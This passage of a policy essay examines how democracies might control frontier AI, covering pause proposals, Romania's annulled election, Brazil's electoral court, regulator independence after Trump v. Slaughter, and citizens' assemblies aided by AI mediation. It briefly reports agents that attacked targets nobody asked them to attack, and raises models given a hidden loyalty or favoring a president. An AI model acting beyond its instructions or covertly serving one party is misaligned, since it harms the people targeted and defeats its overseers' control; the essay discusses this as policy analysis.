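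The drafters can reduce this weakness by deciding what happens when the measurement fails. A rule that applies only after an agency proves that a model has crossed the line favors the company when the evidence is uncertain. The drafters could instead apply the rule unless the company shows that its model is below the line, which favors control but would restrict some harmless models. Either way, someone has to operate the trigger, and that person needs protection from the companies and from the government of the day.

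A *temporary pause* can end after a fixed time or once some condition is met. A fixed-length pause expires by itself, so whoever wants more time must win an extension. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill of the second kind, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would halt advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. The bill would also permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

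Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies that now benefit from congressional inaction would need Congress to pass a law ending the pause. They would want it passed quickly, and almost any law called comprehensive might be enough. They could also use their influence to shape that law in their favor, so the bill would have to state what the law must contain.

### The calls to slow down

People have debated pausing AI training since 2023, when Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Amodei did not sign the letter, and critics such as the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that it focused on hypothetical threats and ignored existing misuse.

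Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense to him because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, and Amodei believed it no longer applied. AI was starting to help build its own successors, which he feared could outrun human understanding. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

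Amodei thought slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, which companies could use for safety research and society for public deliberation. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian states. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

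In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would, among other things, require companies to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

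Several critics thought this was far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by his organization, the AI Futures Project, to estimate the effect of each measure. A 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, though Lifland stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and the six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

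Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's second essay, he changed the lower speed to 85. The disagreement is largely about how much time safety research needs. If another year or two would be enough, a moderate slowdown is reasonable, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

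Others doubt that the company means it. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote on X that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. Common Dreams describes that bill as an industry-written draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's record is mixed, though, because it has also given money to Public First, which campaigned for stricter rules. As a fair test, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

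The delays look short if the aim is democratic control. The Washington panelists expected a year to pass without a comprehensive law, so a delay of about two months would not by itself give Congress time to catch up. An extra year or two would be more useful, but only if legislators used it. Slower progress at the frontier would also leave existing models in use, including ones that can already shift opinions and write constituents' letters, and it would not reduce the campaign money already available.

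A voluntary slowdown is also easy to abandon. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments and accepts that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refused to regulate itself could endanger everyone. Competitors have kept releasing frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four between mid-October and 18 November.

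### The case against haste

In the model, an early law is a weaker version of a good one, but an early law can also be wrong. A statute written in 2023 for chatbots that answer questions might have done little about agents that break into computers. Karnofsky, who wants fast action, accepts that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. The lost progress would include medical and economic benefits, and people who never receive those benefits cannot easily vote to demand them.

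Wrong rules can also become hard to change, for the same reasons Collingridge gave about technology. If a law requires a certain audit, auditing firms will form to perform it and companies will reorganize around passing it, and both will then resist a better test. So far, though, early AI rules have been easier to weaken than their critics feared. Colorado replaced its AI law within about two years, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they began. This lowers the risk of being stuck with a bad rule, but it also means that a good rule may not last.

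Haste can also favor the largest companies. A compliance bill of $20 million a year is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. Amodei would apply his law only to frontier developers, but Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that such a law still lets the incumbents write the rules and shut out competitors. His objection applies less to small firms that never reach the threshold than to a challenger about to cross it. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a slowdown is less attractive to a company that hopes to overtake the leaders.

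Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody yet knows how to judge reliably whether a particular model is safe. A regulator that had to decide anyway might give dangerous work official approval, which can itself become an asset. Westover and Sheffield want stronger limits than Amodei does, so some supporters of regulation also warn against rules that go beyond current knowledge.

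Alarm can also justify emergency powers. After a serious AI incident, a government could ask for authority to shut down models or take control of them, and legislators might grant it within weeks, as they granted surveillance powers in 2001. Le Pogam complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, so the complaint is a little unfair, but a government could ignore that process.

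A president trailing in the polls could declare a popular AI assistant unsafe a month before an election because it was giving accurate but unwelcome answers about his record. If a court reversed the order six weeks later, the election would already be over. A very short sunset makes sense in this case, because the government would have to justify the power again to keep it. An order might lapse after five days unless a judge confirmed it, and the government might have to publish its evidence immediately. This limit would barely slow the response to a real emergency, since five days is long enough to contain a dangerous model while a court reviews the evidence.

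## Institutions insulated from capture: the record of courts, commissions and automatic procedures

A judge who reviews an emergency order against an AI company can protect the public only if the government can't replace her for a ruling it dislikes. Whoever operates a trigger rule needs the same protection. If AI distorts elections and legislatures, a body that is meant to act anyway must be insulated from both. But voters then can't easily remove its members when they think it has made a bad decision, so it is less accountable than the institutions it is supposed to protect.

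How serious this is depends on who appoints the body, what prompts it to act, what it may do, and who can reverse its decisions. The table compares two courts, a temporary commission and a regulator on these four points.

| Body | Who appoints it | What sets it in motion | What it may do | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania's Constitutional Court | The president and the two chambers of parliament, three judges each | Complaints, or its own initiative, as it decided in 2024 | Annul a presidential election | No other Romanian body |
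| Brazil's Superior Electoral Court | Two higher courts supply five of the seven judges, and the president picks two lawyers from lists | Complaints, and for some orders its own initiative | Write campaign rules, remove posts, disqualify candidates | The Supreme Court, on constitutional questions |
| US base closure commission | The president, with the Senate's consent | A law authorizing a round of closures | Recommend one list of bases to close | The president or Congress, but only by rejecting the whole list |
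| US Federal Trade Commission | The president, with the Senate's consent | Its own commissioners | Write rules, bring cases, seek penalties | Courts, and since 2026 a president who can fire the commissioners |

Strength on one test can make up for weakness on another. A commission made up of the president's friends does limited harm if it can only make recommendations, and a court whose rulings nobody can reverse should be allowed to act in very few situations.

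### Militant democracy

The classic argument for giving a democracy such defenses comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German legal scholar who had fled to the United States. In two 1937 articles he set out the doctrine of militant democracy, which lets a democracy restrict people who seek to destroy it. He regarded fascism more as a technique for winning power than as a set of ideas. He thought it worked because democracies gave free speech and legal protection to people who meant to end both, and because it appealed to emotion, which reasoned argument could not defeat. Several European democracies had already banned private militias, political uniforms or subversive parties, and Loewenstein wanted others to follow.

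Loewenstein's doctrine only partly fits AI. The enemies he had in mind marched in uniform and wanted to abolish elections. A company that lobbies against an AI law wants a favorable law, and restricting its political rights as a threat to democracy would abuse the doctrine. A secretly funded campaign that uses thousands of false accounts to elect a candidate fits better, because it exploits the openness of an election while hiding from the people who are supposed to judge it.

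The main objection is that a government with the power to ban dangerous parties will be tempted to declare its strongest rivals dangerous. After the war, West Germany divided this power. The government or either chamber of parliament can ask for a ban, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one, and six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right NPD, because the party had unconstitutional aims but no realistic prospect of achieving them. Requiring such a prospect makes abuse less likely, but it also means that the court acts only against parties strong enough to resist a ban.

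### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first in Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. A poll three weeks earlier had put him at 1%, according to Observator News' *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Two losing candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the vote. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

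Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from four state agencies: the domestic and foreign intelligence services, the telecommunications service and a unit of the interior ministry (Dobrescu, 2025). The notes described manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the whole election.

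The court held that the campaign had misled voters. According to a translation by Radio Moldova, it found that Georgescu's promotional material lacked the labels electoral law requires and that his supporters had exploited the platforms' algorithms. The judges also objected to the opaque use of digital technology and AI, and to undeclared funding. Georgescu had reported spending nothing. Prosecutors say a cryptocurrency trader spent nearly a million dollars on TikTok supporting him. The trader says he simply enjoyed giving away his own money and happened to favor Georgescu.

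Although the court mentioned AI, most of the public evidence concerns coordinated accounts and paid promotion, neither of which requires AI. Russia's role is also less central than many reports suggest. Nicușor Dan, now Romania's president, said in November 2026 that Russian influence was real but had "nothing to do with the annulment". He named opaque funding, unlabeled advertising and manipulated platforms as the grounds, according to Fakti's *Romania’s presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*.

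Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. In the official count, Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes, and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, came third with about 1.77 million. The illegal promotion would have had to win Georgescu up to 350,000 votes, or about one in six of his total, to put him into the runoff. However, fewer than 3,000 votes separated Ciolacu from Elena Lasconi, who came second, so even a tiny effect could have changed who faced Georgescu. Many voters may also have chosen him in protest, according to Septimius Pârvu of the Romanian think tank Expert Forum in Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence*, though he doubts that Georgescu's growth on TikTok was organic.

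### When a court may annul a vote

In January 2025 the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, set out when a court may cancel election results, without judging the Romanian decision itself. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) accepts that a court need not prove that violations changed the result, since that standard would be too high. But the violations must raise genuine and objective doubts about the result. The judges must also explain their evidence and hear the candidates who stand to lose.

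The Commission was more cautious about a court that acts without a complaint. Courts normally rule only on cases brought to them, which limits their power. A court that can annul elections on its own initiative therefore needs a clear legal basis and exceptional circumstances. Romania's court relied on a broad constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. It did not mention the statute that sets out how candidates may seek an annulment. PISM (2024), a Polish research institute, noted that the deadline for complaints had passed.

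The Commission also distinguished a campaign's messages from its funding and presentation. It found it hard to see how a candidate's messages could justify an annulment, because freedom of expression usually protects even doubtful political claims. Hidden funding and unlabeled advertising can justify one if they are serious enough. By this standard, a chatbot that openly campaigned for a candidate and moved opinion by 13 points would give a court no grounds for annulment. Because annulment addresses only concealment, it would leave much of the opinion channel untouched.

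Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* argues that the court breached most of the Commission's principles. That is the outlet's reading, but the criticism is strong on the question of what prompts the court to act. OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024) called the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful, and noted that Iohannis, whose term was about to end, would stay in office until Romanians elected a successor. Ciolacu, who supported the ruling, got another chance at the presidency, though he did not run. Neither fact shows a corrupt motive, but a procedure is easier to trust when the people who supply the evidence don't benefit from the result.

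Norway has a narrower rule. Two-thirds of its parliament can order a new election if an extraordinary event, such as a cyberattack or disinformation campaign, has prevented a significant part of the electorate from voting. A flood of fake messages saying that polling stations had closed might qualify. The rule doesn't cover messages that changed people's minds, which makes it hard to abuse but means it does nothing about persuasion.

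### The rerun and its costs

Romanians voted again in May 2025, after the authorities had barred Georgescu from running. George Simion, the leader of the nationalist party AUR, won 41% in the first round to Dan's 21%, but Dan won the runoff with about 54%. Comparing Simion's 41% with Georgescu's 23% in 2024 would overstate any backlash against the annulment, because Simion had also run in 2024 and won about 14%, which brought their combined share to 37%. The annulment may have strengthened the nationalist vote slightly, and it certainly did not make it disappear.

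The dispute has continued. The European Court of Human Rights declared Georgescu's complaint inadmissible, but this is only a limited endorsement of the annulment because the court has not applied the right to free elections to presidential contests. Pârvu called the annulment a "nuclear decision" and said that Romanians' distrust of politicians had spread to elections. In November 2026 AUR published its own report attacking the ruling. The presidency replied that the report "brings no new arguments to the legal debate" (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). Yet nearly two years after the vote, the official report Dan had promised on Russian interference and campaign funding was still unpublished.

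That delay is a serious weakness. Two days may be too short to test intelligence reports, but there was plenty of time to do so afterward. A better law would require the government to publish its evidence within about three months of an annulment, and let an independent panel question the officials who supplied it. The panel could not restore the cancelled vote, but citizens would learn whether the judges had been right, and agencies would know in advance that the panel would check their claims.

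### Guarantor institutions and Brazil's electoral court

Annulment comes at the end of an election, when every option is bad, but a permanent body can act earlier. Legal scholars use the term *guarantor institutions* for bodies, such as electoral commissions and anti-corruption agencies, that are set up to protect a constitutional value and shielded from the government of the day. In *The New Fourth Branch* (2021), Mark Tushnet justifies them by pointing to a conflict of interest, since politicians who write election rules also compete in the elections. Tarunabh Khaitan, who developed the concept in an article the same year, emphasizes that some constitutional promises, such as the right to fair elections, mean little unless someone has the staff and authority to enforce them.

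Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, part of a system that dates from 1932, is one of the most powerful electoral courts. It runs national elections and also judges disputes about them. Its judges serve two-year terms, renewable once, so no government can fill the court with loyalists for a generation.

The court has acted where Brazil's Congress, under pressure, did not. In May 2023 Congress was about to vote on a bill that would have made online platforms more responsible for the content they carry. Google put a link on its Brazilian home page warning that the bill could increase confusion about what was true. The bill's sponsor, short of votes, asked for a postponement, and the bill stalled. Many religious conservatives also opposed the bill, so Google's campaign was not the only reason. But a regulated company had used its own service to argue against regulation, which is close to what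 the circularity problem predicts.

In February 2024 the electoral court adopted its own rules for that year's municipal elections. They required labels on AI-generated campaign material and banned deepfakes that could help or harm a candidate. They also banned campaigns from using chatbots to simulate conversations with a candidate. A candidate who used a deepfake could lose the right to run or, if already elected, lose the office. Platforms became liable if they failed to promptly remove certain kinds of false or hateful content.

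Critics object that judges imposed by regulation some of what the legislature had declined to pass. They were already uneasy about the court's conduct in 2022. Ten days before that year's presidential runoff, Brazil's electoral court gave itself the power to order false posts removed within two hours and to extend an order to identical posts without a new complaint. It also barred a right-leaning company from releasing a documentary about the stabbing of President Jair Bolsonaro until after the vote. The court wrote the rules, applied them and punished violations. The Supreme Court refused to suspend the new powers, but three of the electoral court's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court, so its review was not a very independent check.

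The court's defenders answer that Bolsonaro had spent months attacking the voting system without evidence, and that his supporters stormed the Supreme Court, Congress and the presidential palace in January 2023. An ordinary court might not have ruled on the false claims until long after the election. The risk of delay is a good argument for speed, but not for letting the same judges perform every task.

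Researchers could partly test whether the court was even-handed by taking a sample of disputed posts, swapping the candidates' names and parties where the text allows, and asking lawyers who don't know the original decisions to apply the rules. If the court had removed many posts from one side that the lawyers would have allowed, and few such posts from the other, that would support the complaint of bias. Counting the orders against each side would not be enough, because one side may have published more falsehoods.

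### One vote on a whole list

An institution can also resist lobbying by changing what legislators vote on. In the 1980s most members of the US Congress agreed that the country had too many military bases, but nearly all defended the ones in their own districts. A 1977 law required so many studies and notices that opponents could delay a closure indefinitely, and for about a decade no major base closed.

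In 1988 Congress gave the task of choosing which military bases to close to an independent commission. Under the procedure used from 1991, the Pentagon drew up a list from published criteria. The commission held hearings, changed the list where the Pentagon had departed from the criteria, and sent it to the president, who had to accept or reject all of it. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list within 45 days. The president could veto that resolution, and 34 senators were enough to uphold the veto. Congress blocked none of the five lists it received between 1988 and 2005.

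The same method could help with AI safeguards that depend on one another. A duty to test models achieves little if inspectors can't see the results or fine a company for lying. Let five such provisions each have an 80% chance of surviving a separate vote. The chance that all five survive is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A single vote on the package would be better even if it had only a 50% chance of passing. But if each provision were useful alone, separate votes would be the better choice, because they would save four of the five on average.

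The comparison with base closures has limits. Legislators wanted the savings from closures and needed protection from blame at home, while many opponents of AI regulation don't want the result at all. Lobbyists will also target whoever writes the list, as many towns did when they hired consultants to plead with the base commission. The president can interfere afterward too. In 1995, a year before he sought reelection, President Clinton accepted the list but promised to preserve jobs at two large air force depots in California and Texas. And if a commission needs a new law each time it acts, Congress can easily leave it idle, even if it is hard to influence. The next round of closures did not come until 2005, and Congress has since refused the Pentagon's requests for another.

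### Time between a petition and a vote

A fixed schedule is even harder to influence through lobbying than a commission. The compulsory debate that Altman wants before a vote on a citizens' initiative, which *The AI Democracy Dilemma* calls a *cooling-off period*, relies on such a schedule. No official has to decide whether a particular campaign is manipulative, so none can misuse that power.

In the trials by Chen and colleagues, more than half of a chatbot's persuasive effect had faded after five weeks. This suggests that if a burst of AI persuasion produced the signatures to put a measure on the ballot, a cooling-off period of several months would remove most of the direct effect. But campaigners can start again a week before the vote, and a cooling-off period protects much less against this because the new effect has little time to fade.

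Waiting also helps whichever side can keep spending. An initiative to regulate AI might qualify soon after a serious incident, then face a year of industry advertising while public anger faded. Long waits are workable in Switzerland, where federal initiatives often reach voters years after the signatures are collected, and the government and parliament use the time to respond or draft an alternative. A country that copied the delay would need to ensure that both sides could reach voters in the meantime, perhaps by sending every household an official booklet with each side's arguments, as Switzerland does.

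### Firing the commissioners

In the United States, Congress used to shield a regulator by giving it several commissioners, whom the president could fire only for a cause such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that he was entitled to do so, overruling the 1935 precedent that had protected them.

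In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts argued against insulation on democratic grounds, saying that officials who exercise the president's power must be removable by him because only then are they accountable to the president "and the President to the people". The Court also doubted that independence produces neutral expertise, reasoning that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the ruling gives presidents a power "unknown even to the English Crown", as quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

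Roberts's argument assumes that elections can correct a president who misuses a regulator. That assumption is reasonable for most subjects, but it is in doubt if AI can distort elections. Voters also can't punish a president for ordering a regulator to drop an investigation if they never learn of the order. On the other hand, insulation would make a commission captured by the industry harder to fix, whereas a newly elected president could now fix it immediately.

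The ruling concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) expects that the president can now remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. On the same day, however, the Court voted five to four to uphold the legal protections of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the Fed's distinct history. A new AI commission would have no such history, so it could not count on the same treatment.

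Congress can still make an agency harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to act. For example, a five-member AI commission might allow at most three members from one party and require four votes for any order. If the president fired both members from the other party, the remaining three could neither shut down a disfavored company's model nor restrain a favored company. Such rules prevent abusive action but make paralysis easier, which would suit a president who wants AI companies left alone.

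A body without enforcement powers is legally safer. HR Dive quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Congress could probably set up its own office to test AI models and publish the results, much as the Government Accountability Office audits federal spending. The office could not fine anyone, but it would give legislators a source of expertise that neither the companies nor the president controlled. The ruling also leaves the states free to protect their own regulators, because it concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution.

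### Spreading authority

If any single body may be captured or purged, one response is to have several. American states can pass their own disclosure and audit laws, and competition, consumer and election authorities can each pursue different violations by the same company. Whether this helps depends on whether one body can act alone or all must agree.

If five regulators each face an independent 30% risk of capture, the chance that all five are captured is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so control almost never fails completely when any one of them can act alone. If all five must agree before anything happens, control works only when none is captured, and the chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Federalism resembles the first arrangement, and passing a federal statute resembles the second. Preemption matters so much to the circularity problem because it replaces many chances of control with one.

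The risks are not really independent, however, because the same campaign network can spend money in every state, and five agencies that summarize evidence with the same AI model could share its bias. Giving a power to more bodies also creates more chances for abuse. If each of five regulators independently had a 5% chance of misusing a power to shut down models, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. It makes sense to give many bodies the power to inspect and publish, but only a few the power to shut down a model, subject to quick review by a court.

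Private auditors are another way to spread authority. In *AI at the Brink*, Carvão, Ancheva and Atir (2025) propose a market of independent auditors, standards that government, industry and civil society write together, and liability for harm. They drew on 49 interviews, about half with members of Congress and their staff and half with AI industry leaders. Their plan avoids creating a new bureaucracy, but auditors who depend on the companies they audit for their next contract have a reason to be lenient.

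An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Factories there had chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly selected a group of factories whose auditors would instead be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and occasionally checked by repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI models are harder to measure than pollution, but a regulator could assign and pay their auditors in the same way. Altman's proposal for public bodies that audit AI systems used in campaigns would also work better with this safeguard.

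Auditors may still miss what a company hides. Nobody appoints the employees who report wrongdoing, and they don't have to wait for an official to open an inquiry. A law can protect them from dismissal, but it also needs to give them more than one place to report. If an engineer finds that her company's assistant favors the president, a hotline to an agency whose head the president can fire is of little use to her. Her report would be much harder to suppress if she also had the right to take it to a state attorney general or a congressional committee.

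Governments can also disperse the companies' power. In Gultasli's interview *Prof. Allen*, the political philosopher Danielle Allen recommends a new era of antitrust action, like the one that broke up American monopolies in the early 20th century. Those monopolies also sought control over politics, and democracy still restrained them, which supports the weak version of the circularity problem over the strong one. But smaller AI companies could lobby together, and competition among them might speed up development.

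### Who creates the guardians

All these designs face a regress. If ordinary legislatures are too distorted to control AI, they may also be too distorted to create an honest body to do it. A law can give judges long terms, but a majority has to pass it and someone has to choose the first judges. A lottery could select some members, but a legislature would still have to authorize it.

The regress is less severe where the institution already exists. Brazil's electoral court could regulate deepfakes without a new statute because earlier generations had given it broad powers for other reasons. Inherited safeguards can also disappear, as the Federal Trade Commission's did after 91 years, and restoring one may take more votes than creating it did. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter* that Congress might need enough votes to override a veto to take powers back from these agencies, because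 few presidents would give up such control.

Voters can sometimes create an oversight body themselves. In 2020 Californians approved an initiative that set up a privacy agency with a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general and the leaders of each legislative chamber appoint the other three, so no single official controls a majority. But those officials can also remove their appointees, and AI could now influence campaigns like the one that passed the initiative.

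A legislature is more likely to create a fair body while its members don't know who will benefit. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has argued that politicians accept strong courts as a kind of insurance when they expect to lose power at some point. To see how this could work, let control of the election regulator be worth 10 units to a party in office, and let a rival's control of it cost that party 15. If *p* is the party's chance of winning the next election, it gains on average from keeping the regulator under political control only when

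10*p* > 15(1 − *p*)

That means *p* must exceed 60%. In a close contest, both parties would do better with an independent regulator. If legislators delay the regulator's start until after two more elections and stagger its appointments, neither side can predict who will choose most of its members.

The uncertainty disappears once one side knows it has the advantage. Republican sponsors paid for more than 90% of the AI advertising that researchers identified in the 2026 midterms, so a ban on such advertising would no longer look neutral to either party. A rule that took effect in 2032 might still seem fair, because the parties' habits could reverse by then, but it would not cover earlier elections. The longer legislators wait to agree on rules, the better they will know which party those rules would hurt.

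Delaying when rules take effect is less likely to win AI companies' support, because they already know they will be regulated. But a company may not know whether it or a rival will build the most powerful system first. While that is uncertain, every company has some reason to accept inspections that would stop the leader from giving its models a hidden loyalty or using them to influence an election. A company that becomes confident it will be first has much less reason to agree.

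## Trials of citizens' assemblies and AI-assisted deliberation

Drawing members by lot is one way to fill an oversight body without letting politicians or companies pick them. A *mini-public* is a small group of citizens chosen by lot to deliberate and recommend or decide. Its members don't run for office, so they need no campaign money, and lobbyists can't cultivate them in advance because nobody knows who they will be. They all get the same briefing and can question experts from several sides. Some mini-publics can also work quickly. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes citizens' councils of about 15 people that meet for a day or two, and citizens' assemblies of about 100 that deliberate for about 20 days.

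### Ovadya's case

In *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), Aviv Ovadya proposed using mini-publics to govern AI. He feared that either a few companies and authoritarian states would control the most powerful systems, or everyone would have them without safeguards. He argued that to avoid both, democracies need to improve their decision-making as fast as AI improves. He would pay members for their time, often forty hours or more, which few voters could spend on one question. An assembly could meet every quarter and get its question just before it starts, so a government would not lose time recruiting members after a problem appeared. AI could translate, summarize evidence and suggest compromises. Companies could use the same method to write rules for their models, with an outside organization in charge of the process.

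Ovadya suggests that this preparation may make members harder to manipulate with AI than ordinary voters. That is plausible while they are in session, but members of a long assembly go home between sessions, where they may ask a chatbot about the day's arguments. AI may also have influenced their opinions before the assembly began.

Participants' satisfaction does not prove that a citizens' assembly succeeded, though accounts of these assemblies often treat it as proof. People can deliberate well and still produce a result that the wider public rejects or that nobody in power has to follow.

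### Taiwan's online assembly

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's government held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and got 1,760 valid responses, according to its *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The organizers picked participants to match the population by age, gender and region, and 447 people spent an afternoon in 44 online groups.

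The lottery could choose only among people who answered. About 88% of participants had a college or graduate degree. People who need a computer or the internet for work made up 93% of participants, though the organizers had wanted about 54%.

Participants learned a little, getting about half a question more right on a quiz afterward. Their views changed most on making platforms disclose their algorithms, with support falling 27.5 points to 55.6%. They may have heard good arguments against disclosure, or the briefing and the experts may have been slanted. The ministry reports no comparison group, so its figures can't be used to tell which. The assembly also didn't settle whether platforms or the government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity. In the final survey, 85% agreed that platforms should and 86% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% agreed with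 both.

Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, describes a more decisive event. In Tang's account, a language model combined ideas from 45 rooms into one package, more than 85% of participants were happy with it, and legislators, seeing this, passed the necessary laws by July. Tang also cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%, and calls the problem "all but solved".

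The ministry's report instead lists the support for separate proposals. It says the assembly's views matched the cabinet's recently drafted anti-fraud bill. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024) notes that the government and parliament had prioritized fighting fraud since 2022. The assembly therefore supported an effort already under way, though it may have sped up the law or made it stricter. Comparing drafts from before and after 23 March would show whether the assembly changed the text.

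Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* reports that the ministry designated four foreign advertising platforms that must comply with the law and proposed rules on removing fraudulent ads and checking advertisers' identities. Tang mentions a fine of nearly NT$20 million on Facebook under the law. But the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. Fraudsters have plainly kept trying, though that count covers scams of every kind and so doesn't refute the 94% figure.

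The assembly's views were not binding. In *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, Ministry of Digital Affairs officials promised only to use them as "important references". The minister wanted to act on them, but the next assembly might not have a minister who does.

### A machine that drafts agreement

Taiwan's organizers used software to manage speaking turns. Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*, which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does more of the mediator's work. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

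1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion, for example on lowering the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count of these predictions selects the best ones.
4. The members rank the selected drafts themselves and criticize the winner.
5. The system writes new drafts in response, and the members vote again.

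According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a little over 56% of participants preferred AI-written statements to those of people acting as mediators. Groups were also less divided afterward. The AI's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave minorities extra weight.

The researchers repeated the exercise as a "virtual citizens' assembly" with a representative British sample. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes three weekly one-hour sessions with no expert testimony. Participants never spoke directly to one another. The trial therefore shows that AI can draft text that small groups like, but not that it helps them understand a difficult policy. No official had to respond to the statements.

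People can also agree on a statement that is too vague to be useful. "AI needs sensible rules that protect people without blocking progress" might please everyone but give a legislator no guidance. Tessler and colleagues accept that this problem could get worse in large groups. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results in clusters of ten tables. People could inspect the statements at every stage, and they would need to, because a view held by 200 people could disappear at the first stage if only two of them sat at each table.

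### When an AI company is the host

AI companies have also run exercises. Ovadya describes a Meta forum that covered 32 countries and 19 languages. He also describes an OpenAI program, which he advised, that funded ten experiments in democratic input. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. When Anthropic released Claude 3 the next year, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

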